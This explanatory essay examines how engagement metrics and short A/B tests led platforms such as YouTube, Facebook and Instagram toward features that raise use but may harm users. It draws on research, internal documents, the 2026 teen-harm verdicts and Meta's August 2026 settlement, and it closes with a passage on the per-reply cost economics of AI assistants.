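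| Level | Typical number | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | Daily users or revenue | A quarter or a year |
| Team target | Extra daily users, compared with people who did not get the team's new features | 6 to 12 months |
| Launch decision | Extra clicks or posts seen in an A/B test | 1 to 2 weeks |
| Ranking formula | The chance that this person will click on this post | The next few seconds |

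Each metric in a company's hierarchy is a proxy for the one above it. Suppose a company wants more daily users and gives its notifications team six months to raise them by 1%. The team tests 40 ideas for two weeks each, using sessions as a proxy for daily users, and launches the ten that raise sessions most. Some of the ten tell people things they wanted to know, while others nag them with news that someone they barely know has posted. Because the team selects only on sessions, it launches both kinds, even if nobody on the team prefers nagging.

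The number of tests makes this more serious. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) reports that platforms with over 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year. It draws on a workshop with experts from 15 platforms and four universities. One participant described how a proxy can stop being useful. A company might notice that people who are active a week after a change tend to be active two months later. If a team then sends everyone a notification every seven days, the one-week number rises but no longer predicts much.

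Experiments are only one input into a launch decision, and many companies also track the quality of what they show users. But satisfaction is much harder to measure than use. Two platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that they surveyed users about satisfaction when judging new features, and most ranking changes did not change the answers detectably. An internal Facebook document called such measures "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". So the people deciding on a launch will often have a precise estimate of the gain in use but no usable estimate of the harm. One Meta employee quoted by the US District Court for the Northern District of California worried that "driving sessions" gave the company an incentive to make its product more addictive.

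### A change that wins the test and loses users

A hypothetical app has 1,000 users who each open it 30 times a month, and 2% of them leave every month. A new kind of notification makes people open the app 5% more often, and for two months nothing else changes. From the third month on, 3% leave each month because people have started to tire of the interruptions.

| | Without the notifications | With them |
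|---|---|---|
| Sessions in month 1 | 30,000 | 31,500 |
| Sessions in month 8 | 26,040 | 25,980 |
| Sessions in month 12 | 24,020 | 23,000 |
| Sessions over the whole year | 322,900 | 327,200 |
| Users remaining after a year | 785 | 708 |

A two-week test would show a 5% gain and no extra departures, so the team would launch the notifications. Even a year-long test would show a gain if the team only counted total sessions, because the early gains outweigh the later losses. By the end of that year, the app would have almost 10% fewer users than without the notifications.

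Reversals like this seem to be uncommon. Most participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop did not see them as a widespread problem and thought published research exaggerates them because reversals make interesting stories. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the launch decision would have been the same after two weeks as after two months. Microsoft researchers looked for an experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction and couldn't find one.

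This is only partly reassuring. In the example above, the two-week and two-month results would also agree, because the damage starts later. Companies run few experiments for longer than two months, and they usually stop the ones with very large effects early.

The known exceptions often involve content quality. Facebook removed some quality scores from the ranking formula for a random group of users. The scores that mattered most were the ones that counted against clickbait and pages that exist mainly to show ads. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts than everyone else, but after two years they were less active. Microsoft deliberately gave some users of its search engine, Bing, worse results. At first they searched harder to finish the same task, which could look like higher engagement, but they gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

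Longer tests that measure only use also can't show whether users are better off. A feature that keeps people scrolling past midnight might raise use after two weeks and still be raising it after two years, in which case the short test would have correctly predicted the long-run result.

### YouTube's billion hours

YouTube's recommendations originally favored videos that people clicked on. Cristos Goodrow, an engineering executive there, illustrated the problem in YouTube's 2021 account of the system. Someone looking for Wimbledon highlights might click on a promising thumbnail and find a fan in a bedroom talking about the match. They might click on several more videos like that before finding any tennis, and the system would count each of those clicks as a success.

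In 2012 YouTube began to favor videos that kept people watching longer, including what they watched afterwards. Views immediately fell by 20%. Viewing time rose at once and kept rising, according to YouTube's explanation that year. The company took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they found. It also said it had room to grow, since the average household watched several hours of television a day. More viewing, it added, gave its partners more chances to earn revenue.

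That autumn, YouTube's chief executive, Salar Kamangar, and his deputies set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016. That would equal about 20% of the time people spent watching television, according to Efrati's *YouTube Revenue Lags Forecasts as Competition Mounts*. People were then watching about 4 billion hours a month, or some 130 million a day, so viewing had to grow more than sevenfold. YouTube reached the goal in October 2016 and celebrated it as a milestone (YouTube, 2017).

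A target like this affects much more than the recommendation software. Bergen and Shaw (2019) report in *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’* that YouTube used its main metrics to guide most business and technical decisions, including how it paid staff. YouTube turned autoplay on by default in 2015, with a year left to reach the goal. Starting the next video automatically is an obvious way to add hours, but the timing doesn't prove that YouTube made the change to meet the goal.

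A Bloomberg investigation found that YouTube executives were "unable or unwilling" to act on staff warnings about extreme and misleading videos because they were too focused on viewing time and other measures of engagement. One employee proposed a solution and left in 2016 after YouTube rejected it. According to Android Authority's *YouTube execs reportedly ignored employee warnings about toxic videos* (2019), the company announced a similar solution in early 2019. That year YouTube began demoting videos that came close to breaking its rules, and the time Americans spent watching such videos through its recommendations fell by 70%.

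But in 2015, in the middle of its push for a billion hours, YouTube noticed sensational, tabloid-style videos on people's homepages and began to demote them. After three weeks, viewing time was down by 0.5%, and a team running a test of ordinary length would probably have dropped the idea. After about two and a half months, viewing time was up by 0.5%. The case suggests that the length of a test can matter as much as the metric. It also shows that a watch-time goal can favor better content, though it is less clear what YouTube would have done if the loss had been permanent.

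YouTube later added surveys that ask some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. It counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime", and trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer. Goodrow wrote that he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language, and that YouTube did not want viewers to regret their time. Channels TV's *YouTube Exec Says Goal Was Viewer Value Not Addiction* (2026) reports that he said in court in February 2026 that YouTube "is not designed to maximize time", and that the plaintiff's lawyer confronted him with the billion-hour goal.

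Satisfaction surveys can help identify videos that viewers regret watching, but they can't detect harm that viewers don't notice or that falls on other people. Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher, told Bergen and Shaw that loyal fans of extremist channels give those channels glowing reviews. Goodrow similarly said that some people are very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat.

### Facebook's meaningful social interactions

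In January 2018 Facebook said it would rank posts by how likely they were to start conversations, especially between friends and relatives. It called the new goal "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Zuckerberg said the change would make the feed better for people and that he expected them to spend less time on Facebook.

The Wall Street Journal published the original weights in 2021, using leaked documents. A like counted for one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text for five, and a substantial comment for 30. Facebook adjusted these points according to how close the people were to each other. The formula did not directly distinguish good conversations from fights. Long comments between old friends are probably a good sign, but strangers also write them when they are angry with each other.

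Facebook compared people who had the new MSI ranking with people who did not. The number of users reporting the highest level of satisfaction was 0.5% higher with MSI ranking, and a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being after six months.

Other internal research was more worrying. A 2019 analysis found that posts with higher predicted engagement were much more likely to be low quality by Facebook's own scoring. In 2020 staff found that users were less likely to rate the posts with the widest reach "good for the world" and more likely to rate them "bad for the world". The Journal reported that researchers also warned that misinformation and violent content were especially common among reshared posts, and that political parties in Europe told Facebook the change had pushed them toward more negative messages.

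The two sets of findings can both be right. An experiment changes the feed for some users, while publishers keep writing for everyone. If parties write angrier posts because the formula rewards such posts, the posts appear in the feeds of users inside and outside the experiment, so comparing the two groups doesn't measure that effect. Cunningham and colleagues make the same point about ranking experiments in general.

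Staff proposed several fixes, one of which was to stop boosting posts that the software predicted people would reshare many times. Facebook did this for some political and health posts in 2020, but the Journal reported that Zuckerberg did not want to extend it to other subjects if it meaningfully reduced MSI, the metric Facebook had adopted to improve the feed.

Facebook did adopt other fixes. In a 15-day test in 2020, it added predictions of whether people would find political posts worth their time, which cut views of misinformation by 12%. In 2021 it stopped ranking political posts higher when someone was likely to comment on or share them. It also reduced the weight of the angry emoji in stages, from five times that of a like to zero. The Washington Post reported that after the final cut in 2020, people saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and their activity on Facebook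 did not fall. If that is right, then for at least part of the time the emoji carried weight, Facebook was accepting a harm that earned it nothing.

### How more use can mean a worse product

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show that a company could make this kind of mistake even if it cared only about its users. In their model, the platform wants to make people happy but can see only what they do. They compare the platform to a host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

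Each user has an impulsive side and a considered side, and only the considered side's preferences count as what the user really wants. Someone visiting the platform looks at one item after another. Three numbers describe the content:

- *v* is the average value of an item while the user still wants to be there.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the considered side still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive side, which then goes straight to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

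Every item also costs the user *W*, the value of what they could be doing instead. On average, the considered side wants 1/(1 − *q*) items. After that, the user gets nothing from further items but can't leave until one fails to hook the impulsive side, which takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. So the expected length of a visit is

1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

and its expected value to the user is

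(*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The considered side also decides whether to visit at all, and stays away if this value is negative. Suppose *v* is 3 and *W* is 1:

| Content | *q* | *p* | Items per visit | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Stays interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 5 |
| Harder still | 0.8 | 0.90 | 14 | 1 |
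| Slightly harder again | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

An A/B test that measured only the length of visits would not distinguish the second row from the third. Both changes double the length, but one doubles the value to the user and the other halves it. In the last two rows, engagement climbs steadily until the user suddenly quits, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey." A company that tracked only the length of visits would have no warning that the user was about to quit.

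Some moreishness can be good if it comes with better content. Suppose that *q* stays at 0.8 and the average value of an item is 3 + *p*, so the most gripping items are also somewhat more enjoyable. The user is best off when *p* is about 0.55, but a platform that maximises the length of visits would choose about 0.94, at which the user gains nothing from visiting. Removing everything that appeals to impulse would therefore also be a mistake, though a smaller one than maximising the length of visits.

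Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content isn't the best for users, either it is more "moreish" (it leaves people wanting more), or it holds their interest for longer while giving them less per item, as a long series of instructional videos does when one short video would do. Engagement is a good guide when little of the content is moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

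A platform can look for signs that its content is moreish even if it can't measure the three numbers directly. If visits get longer while fewer people visit, the content is probably becoming more moreish. Reminders to take a break can also help reveal this, because people who are merely hooked will tend to leave, while those who still want to be there will carry on. And if autoplay raises viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, gossip is probably more moreish.

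The model's users don't form habits, and they know how a visit will affect them, so they stay away from a platform that would make them worse off. Real people are unlikely to be this careful. Allcott and colleagues found evidence of habit formation, which could keep someone visiting well past the point where the model's user would quit. If so, a platform could make its users worse off without the company seeing even a fall in visitors.

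### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a feed ranked by engagement shows people what they say they want. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each one came from.

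When asked whether they wanted to see more tweets like the ones they were shown, people rated tweets from the ranked feed on average only 0.06 standard deviations higher than tweets from the chronological feed. They rated the ranked feed's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The ranked feed's tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility toward political opponents, by 0.24. Reading them left people feeling worse about their political opponents.

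Twitter had kept some users on a chronological feed since 2016, and they saw about 38% fewer tweets a day than users with the ranked feed. Ranking was therefore associated with much heavier use, although users liked the tweets it selected only slightly more. Users may still have wanted the extra use, since a slightly better feed might be worth much more of their time. But it would be hard to argue that they had asked for the political part of the feed.

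Milli and colleagues also built each participant a third feed of the ten tweets that person most wanted to see, out of the roughly 20 they had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But most of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Ranking by what people say they want could make a feed more pleasant but also more one-sided.

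The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The third feed drew on very few tweets, about half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement. The study also took only one snapshot of each feed. If years of ranking had led people to write angrier tweets, the chronological feed would contain them too, and the comparison would understate the effect of ranking.

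### Do metrics only express the business model?

One could reasonably object that selecting features by metrics is just an indirect effect of advertising, since YouTube's own explanation in 2012 mentioned revenue. On this view, changing the metric would achieve little.

But the business model alone would not explain why a company persistently chose features that lost it money, as Facebook seems to have done with notifications. In an experiment lasting more than a year, Facebook sent some people only the notifications most relevant to them. They spent less time on Facebook at first, but after a year they were spending more time than people who still received the usual number. Sigerson and colleagues cite this as one of the rare cases in which an effect reversed in the long run. A typical, shorter test would have favored the usual number of notifications, even though sending fewer was better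 for users and probably for advertising revenue too.

Sending the notifications that people are most likely to click on is a related mistake, because many of those people would have opened the app anyway. Meta (2022) describes a model that Instagram used to pick the notifications that cause extra activity instead. Instagram then sent substantially fewer notifications and saw no decline in engagement, so some of the earlier ones had apparently not increased it.

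Annoying features can be good for business, even in the long run. When Pinterest tested badges, its number of daily users initially rose by 7%. The gain shrank over more than a year but was still 2.5%, so a company that cared only about long-run use would keep the badges. It is unclear how much notifications contribute to problematic use. *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use* (2019) found that people who reported such use received 27.4% more notifications than others, but they may have had more active friends.

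Like counts are a less clear case. An internal Instagram study found that hiding them reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% and had no effect on general well-being. Instagram made hiding them optional, and almost everyone kept them. The default made a large difference. According to another internal document, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to choose to, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default. These results don't show whether Instagram kept the counts to protect engagement or because it thought a 2% improvement did not justify changing the app for everyone.

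The 2023 Instagram presentation that linked problematic use to churn bears more directly on the objection. It also reported that 56% of the teenagers surveyed found it difficult to manage their time on social media. If such problems led teenagers to delete the app, a two-week test would probably miss the cost to Meta. But some people who deactivated Facebook in the 2019 study later returned, so that cost could be smaller than it looks.

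A company's source of revenue narrows its choice of metric but doesn't determine it. YouTube depended on advertising both when it maximised views and when it later maximised hours watched. A few years after that change, Facebook, which also relied on advertising, was publicly counting a view whenever someone saw a video for three seconds, according to Business Insider, though it may have used a different metric internally. Netflix tracked viewing time when it had no ads to sell.

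The objection is right about which mistakes companies are likely to correct. A feature that drives people away eventually costs an ad-funded company money, and a long enough experiment can reveal the loss. This is how Facebook learned to send fewer notifications. But if a feature keeps people coming back to something they regret, even a perfect measure of long-run use will count it as a success. To reduce that regret, the company would have to measure it separately and be willing to give up some revenue.

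## What internal documents say about motives

Lawsuits by individuals, school districts and state attorneys general over harm to young people have revealed some of what Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok knew about unwanted use, and what their managers were aiming for. Many of the cases were brought in California's state courts or before a federal judge in Oakland. Two sources are especially useful. One is the June 2026 order in which the US District Court for the Northern District of California sent the states' claims against Meta to trial. The other is *Unsealed Court Documents Show Teen Addiction Was Big Tech's "Top Priority"* (2026), a list of exhibits published by The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group that wants Congress to regulate these companies.

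The documents mention money, rivals and internal targets. But they are mostly about which users to pursue, and very few explain why a company built a particular feature.

### What a teenager was worth

In September 2018, Meta staff prepared slides that put the lifetime value of a 13-year-old user at roughly $270. Facebook earned 0.4 cents a minute from American desktop users in 2022. At that rate, a user would bring in $270 by spending about 18 minutes a day on the site for ten years.

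Companies of all kinds estimate what a customer will bring in over the years, even if Meta's figure sounds callous. They often use the estimate to decide how much to spend on attracting new customers, and Netflix could do the same. Meta's estimate shows that it had a financial reason to recruit teenagers and keep them, but not how much it would gain if each of them stayed longer every day. A November 2018 report subtitled "The Young Ones are the Best Ones" found that people who joined young were more likely to keep using the product. It too shows a reason to recruit teenagers, but not how much Meta would gain from longer daily use.

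Other documents connect engagement with advertising more directly. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Meta staff discussed showing teenagers fewer ads on Instagram Reels to increase their engagement and "maximize long-term revenue growth". They discussed the same strategy for Facebook. Meta would give up some ad revenue at first but expected to earn more later because, the states argued, users bring in more ad revenue as adults. Citing testimony from Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, the court also said that Meta has to maintain or increase its users and their engagement to keep its revenue up.

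This is good evidence that Meta's managers saw engagement as a source of advertising revenue. It is weaker evidence that a company without ads would have acted differently, because newspapers sell students cheap subscriptions for a similar reason.

Google's reasoning was broader. A 2020 presentation on the business case for children's products predicted that introducing children to Google early would lead to "brand trust and loyalty over their lifetime". Google sells phones and software as well as ads, so it would benefit from that loyalty in several ways.

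### Keeping teenagers from rivals

The clearest document about competition is a 2023 Instagram slide deck. It suggested using school networks to attract new users and compete better with Snap, and making Instagram "integral to navigating school relationships", especially when students graduate or change schools. In another document, Meta staff noted that Facebook had about 5 million monthly web visitors in the US who were under 13, its minimum age, and that "Google+ is way behind in this segment".

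Schools mattered because teenagers go where their friends are. In 2016 a Meta employee wrote that engaging most of the teenagers in a school or area was crucial to getting people there to spend more time on Meta's products, particularly messaging. Two years later, Instagram planned to recruit well-connected students aged 13 to 17 as "ambassadors" at their high schools. A company that wins over a whole school gains users who will find it hard to leave unless their friends leave too, which is the trap described earlier.

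But most of these plans concern recruitment, and a company can respond to a rival by recruiting more aggressively without making its feed more addictive. The documents about short video are more relevant to the disputed features. In a February 2023 email exchange about appealing to teenagers, YouTube staff called Shorts, which the company built to compete with TikTok, "our big thing for teen appeal".

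Mark Zuckerberg argued in court in Los Angeles in February 2026 that competition makes Meta more careful. Asked about well-being, he said that if people don't feel safe in a community, "that's not sustainable" and they eventually join another one (Michigan Public, *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'*, 2026). This is essentially Rosenquist and colleagues' prediction. The argument is more plausible for bullying or unwanted messages, which users notice, than for a feed that keeps them up an hour too late. It also assumes that teenagers can leave easily, which the school strategy was meant to make less likely.

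### Time spent as a goal

In 2016 a Meta employee wrote in an email that "Mark has decided" teenagers would be the company's top priority for the first half of 2017. The Tech Oversight Project's *Meta's Unsealed Internal Documents Prove Years of Deliberate Harm and Inaction* (2025), a summary of a plaintiffs' brief, quotes Zuckerberg as wanting "teen time spent" to be the top goal of 2017. The federal court cites another document that listed company goals, including a 12% increase in time spent, and called American teenagers "key".

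These goals rule out the version of the metrics explanation in which small teams chase clicks and nobody at the top intends the result. Zuckerberg wanted teenagers to spend more time on Meta's products and made that a priority for the whole company, though he may have thought the extra time was good for them. The goals don't show why he wanted this. He could have chosen time spent because it brings in advertising revenue, because Snapchat was gaining users, or because he took it as a sign that people liked the product.

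Targets influenced what staff considered building. One undated document discussed "School Blasts", mass notifications sent during the school day to gain high school users. It is one of the few documents that link a disputed feature, push notifications, to a stated purpose. In 2015 an employee joked that the company needed to "optimize for" students sneaking a look at their phones during chemistry.

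A growth target can also keep a company from adopting a safety measure. According to The Tech Oversight Project, Meta's growth team had estimated by 2020 that making teenagers' Instagram accounts private by default would lose it 1.5 million monthly active teenagers a year. The group says Meta decided against the change at the time for this reason, and only began introducing such defaults in 2024. A subscription service would not have wanted to lose those users either, so the episode is better evidence of the influence of a growth target than of advertising in particular.

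YouTube had targets for teenagers too. In the 2023 emails, staff described teen-specific "fun, engagement, and responsibility OKRs" (objectives and key results, a common system of measurable goals). Responsibility was one of these goals, but a company can measure engagement every day, and other documents suggest that YouTube had no comparable measure of well-being.

### What staff knew about the harm

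If companies selected harmful features without noticing the harm, staff should have been surprised to learn about it. Many were not.

A YouTube review in February 2018 concluded that autoplay "could be potentially disrupting sleep patterns" and that limiting it at night could help people sleep more. YouTube had turned autoplay on by default three years earlier, so the review cannot explain that decision, but it shows that staff had a specific fix to consider. In a 2021 presentation on autoplay, someone asked how the company was measuring well-being and answered, "we're not?" In a draft on teenagers' well-being, staff wrote that they did not know whether YouTube's break and bedtime reminders worked and had not "looked too deeply". They listed long, unintentional use that displaces sleep or time with friends as one of the two biggest problems for teenagers on YouTube.

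So YouTube's staff knew enough to suspect harm but had not measured it well. This is what one would expect from the metrics explanation, except that by 2021 people inside the company had pointed out the gap in measurement, so it was no longer an oversight.

TikTok staff wrote more bluntly in a September 2021 strategy document that "compulsive usage on TikTok is rampant" and that users needed better tools to manage it. They had also learned from internal research that users' belief that TikTok was addictive put them off more than anything else. This supports an assumption in several of the economic models, that a platform loses some use by being addictive. But it gives TikTok a reason to change what users believe, which it might do without making the product less addictive.

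Meta seems to have understood the difference. One of its documents suggested that tools such as Take a Break were useful as "proof points" but had done little to change behavior. Another described time restrictions as part of a public affairs strategy to win over parents. Meta's figures showed that millions of teenagers used its apps between midnight and 4 a.m. in a typical week.

Meta also tried to measure the harm. In 2018 it surveyed 20,000 American Facebook users, and The Tech Oversight Project says the results showed some level of social media addiction in 58% of them. Nearly all of these cases were mild, with only 3.1% of the users surveyed having a severe one. Facebook's researchers published the 3.1% figure the following year.

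Meta's most disputed research is Project Mercury, a 2020 study in which people stopped using Facebook and Instagram for a week. They reported less anxiety, depression and loneliness. Meta halted the study and did not publish it. The plaintiffs' brief says Meta blamed the results on negative media coverage. It also quotes an employee who worried that if bad results leaked, Meta would look like a tobacco company that had kept quiet about cigarettes.

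Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the company stopped Project Mercury because its method was flawed. He said the study showed only that people who already thought Facebook was bad for them felt better when they quit. The criticism is reasonable, because participants know they have quit and may expect to feel better. But it also applies to published experiments of this kind, and Meta could have avoided the problem by surveying people in its feature tests, who don't know they are taking part. Project Mercury tested the effect of quitting the apps altogether, so even with a perfect method it could not have shown which features did the damage or why Meta built them.

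### How far the documents can be trusted

The companies deny that they set out to make their products addictive. Meta told the BBC in 2018 that "at no stage" did wanting something to be addictive factor into its design process. When a senator suggested in 2021 that holding more people's attention for longer was part of the business model, Antigone Davis, Meta's head of safety, replied that this was "not actually how we build our products". Her answer is hard to reconcile with the goals for teen time spent. Zuckerberg agreed in a deposition that problematic use was a real issue for a meaningful portion of users.

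At the Los Angeles trial, Meta's lawyer emphasized that scientists disagree about whether social media addiction exists, and Google's lawyer said that YouTube was not social media and that using it was not an addiction (Fortune, 2026). Meta made a similar argument in Oakland, adding that even if some employees believed its products were addictive, the executives who publicly denied it did not necessarily share that belief.

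Meta is right that an employee's opinion is not company policy. The remark "IG is a drug" came from a conversation between colleagues, one of whom complained that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, did not want to hear about dopamine. The conversation is evidence that the concern existed inside the company and perhaps that it reached Mosseri, but not that he accepted it or built anything because of it.

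The plaintiffs also chose the excerpts, and short quotations can mislead. A 2018 YouTube slide deck reviewing outside literature contains the sentence "Researchers feel that YT is built with the intention of being addictive". The sentence describes other people's views, but quoted alone it looks like a confession. Meta staff wrote in 2018 that Facebook use was correlated with lower well-being, but The Tech Oversight Project notes that they also said the effect reversed when researchers followed people over time. The 2023 Instagram slides about competing with Snap and several other exhibits are heavily redacted, and the missing passages could make the companies look better or worse.

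One Meta document comes closer to showing intent. In it, staff discussed using knowledge of adolescent biology to guide product strategy, observed that teenagers are sensitive to dopamine, and wrote, "This presents opportunities for us." The court's quotation omits text just before that sentence. Knowing what was omitted and whether any team acted on the idea would help in judging intent.

Counting the documents that mention each motive would be a poor way to choose between the three explanations. Staff write about targets constantly because they organize their work around them. They have less need to write that Meta sells advertising, which everyone there knows, so a motive can matter a great deal and still appear in few documents. Most of the exhibits also date from 2015 or later, when the news feed, the like button and automatic video already existed, so they are better evidence of why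 companies kept and extended these designs than of why they first adopted them.

### Two verdicts and an order

The first verdicts came in New Mexico on March 24, 2026, and in Los Angeles on March 25, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026).

The Los Angeles plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman, said she started using social media at age 6 and later suffered from depression and suicidal thoughts. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial. The jury found that Meta and Google had negligently designed features such as infinite scroll and autoplay and had failed to warn users of the risks, and it awarded $6 million (Scientific American). In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

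In this verdict, the jury held the companies responsible for harm to one person. It did not have to decide whether advertising, competition or internal targets led the companies to build the features, because negligence depends on whether a company took reasonable care. Meta could have been just as negligent if it had added autoplay only to keep up with Snapchat.

New Mexico sued Meta under its consumer protection and public nuisance laws. After the verdict, a court ordered Meta to finance a $567 million fund to reduce harm to young people. That case also concerned what Meta did and what it told the public, and the court did not have to decide which commercial pressure was responsible.

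The June 2026 order in Oakland concerned claims by 29 states, and it decided even less about cause. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers was considering whether there was enough evidence for a trial, so she had to read the evidence in the way most favorable to the side opposing each motion, usually the states. She concluded that a jury could reasonably find that Meta had designed its platforms to be addictive and had misled the public about it, but she did not find that Meta had done either.

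She had also narrowed the case long before. Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from many claims over what their users post, limited the states' claims about unfair design to filters that alter a person's appearance, time-restriction tools, and Instagram's support for multiple accounts. The remaining claims did not cover infinite scroll, autoplay or ranking, which are central to the dispute over engagement.

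The part of the order most relevant to the advertising explanation concerns the states' demand that Meta give up the profits it had made from its conduct. Their expert, Carl Saba, calculated advertising profits from people who, as teenagers, had averaged more than half an hour a day on Meta's platforms, and repeated the calculation for thresholds up to five hours. Meta objected that he had not shown that these people would have stayed away if Meta had behaved differently, or that more time meant more profit.

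The first objection is strong. Some teenagers would have used Instagram for two hours a day without any of the disputed designs, so only part of the profit from heavy users can be attributed to those designs. To measure that part, Saba would have had to estimate how much the teenagers would have used a differently designed app. The second objection is harder to accept from a company that planned to show teenagers fewer ads because it expected higher engagement to pay off later. The judge left both questions for trial.

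### The settlement of August 2026

The trial began on August 18, 2026, and could have tested these arguments. The Next Web's *Opening statements begin in the biggest consumer protection case in the US* (2026) explains that the jury was only advisory and that the judge would decide the case. Meta settled in the second week, before either the jury or the judge reached a decision.

The main agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Texas made a separate agreement for more than $1 billion, so some headlines put the total at $18 billion. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. When California announced the deal in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), it still needed court approval. Gonzalez Rogers signed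 it the same day, August 26, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

The central change is a limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram for users under 18, along with a block from midnight to 6 a.m. Both are defaults that only a parent can loosen. Messaging doesn't count toward the limit, and neither do videos of at least 22 minutes. The agreement treats the five disputed features very differently:

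| Feature | New terms for users under 18 |
|---|---|
| Infinite scroll | No direct restriction, but pauses after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day and a notice after 15 minutes of continuous use |
| Autoplay | An off switch that is easy to find, which parents can lock |
| Push notifications | Off from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and muted during school hours, with some exceptions |
| Personalised recommendations | The option of a chronological feed from accounts they follow |
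| Like counts | Hidden unless a supervising parent allows them |

The pauses restore some of the stopping cues that endless feeds removed. The chronological feed will probably have less effect because teenagers have to choose it, and Instagram's own like-count research, described earlier, showed that defaults matter a lot. Meta must, however, offer the feed every 90 days unless teenagers turn the reminders off, and it may not steer their choice.

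The agreement is also unusually explicit about competition. If TikTok, YouTube and Snap all become bound by equivalent rules, the limit for teenagers will fall to one hour per app and two hours across Meta's apps, and the nightly block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta will pay about $12 billion over ten years, and about $5 billion more if its most profitable rivals take on comparable payments. C.J. Mahoney, Meta's chief legal officer, said that "this framework will only work if all our peers join us".

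Competition for teenagers' time gives Meta a good reason to want this. A teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can open TikTok, so Meta loses that time to a rival. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General Over Alleged Harms*, points out that common rules would reduce this disadvantage. They would work like the agreement in Ichihashi and Kim's model, in which all the platforms earn more by limiting costly addictive features together. But Meta also benefits from presenting the problem as one that no company can solve alone. In Bansal and Hendrix (2026), *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, Haley Hinkle of the children's advocacy group Fairplay says Meta had "all the resources in the world" to protect children from the start. Meta could have introduced private accounts and muted notifications at night without TikTok doing the same,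 although they would have reduced use somewhat.

The parties also planned for new rivals. The stricter limits can lapse if another app gains at least 5 million American teenage users a month who spend an average of 30 minutes a day on it, and that app doesn't accept the same rules. Products that are mainly AI chatbots don't count.

None of this changes how Meta makes money or how many companies it competes with. The main settlement costs at most $17.2 billion over ten years, or less than 1% a year of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion (Newsday, 2026). Meta now earns nothing from another minute of scrolling by a teenager who has reached two hours, which removes part of the advertising incentive to keep the heaviest teenage users scrolling. Longer use by adults, and by teenagers below the limit, is as valuable to Meta as before. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, also complains in *Meta Reaches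 $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) that the underlying data practices still need attention.

Individuals and school districts can continue their own lawsuits, but some may also end without a ruling. During jury selection for the second Los Angeles trial, Meta settled with the plaintiff, leaving Snap as the only defendant, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*.

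The settlement could still produce better evidence than the trials have. Meta must give an independent auditor data on how well the pauses work, including separate figures for teenagers who average more than 60 and more than 90 minutes a day. But Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit that studies platforms, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the auditor's reports confidential.

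## What AI assistants earn from more use

Facebook spends very little when someone scrolls for an extra minute, because it shows them posts that other people have already written. OpenAI has to generate a new reply each time someone sends ChatGPT another message. Each reply is cheap, but the costs add up, and a company's heaviest users can become its least profitable ones. The maker of an assistant gains from extra use only if that use leads someone, such as the user, an employer or an advertiser, to pay more.

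### What one more reply is worth

OpenAI does not publish the cost of a reply, so any estimate needs assumptions. Sacra, which researches private companies, puts the cost of running OpenAI's models at $8.4 billion in 2025 and a projected $14.1 billion in 2026. ChatGPT has more than 1 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Suppose the average user gets five replies a day, or 1,825 a year. If the whole $14.1 billion went on those replies, each would cost about 0.8 cents. But businesses supply more than half of OpenAI's revenue and presumably account for much of the computing, so the calculations below use assumed costs of 0.3 cents per reply for free users and 1 cent for subscribers and businesses, who get more capable models.

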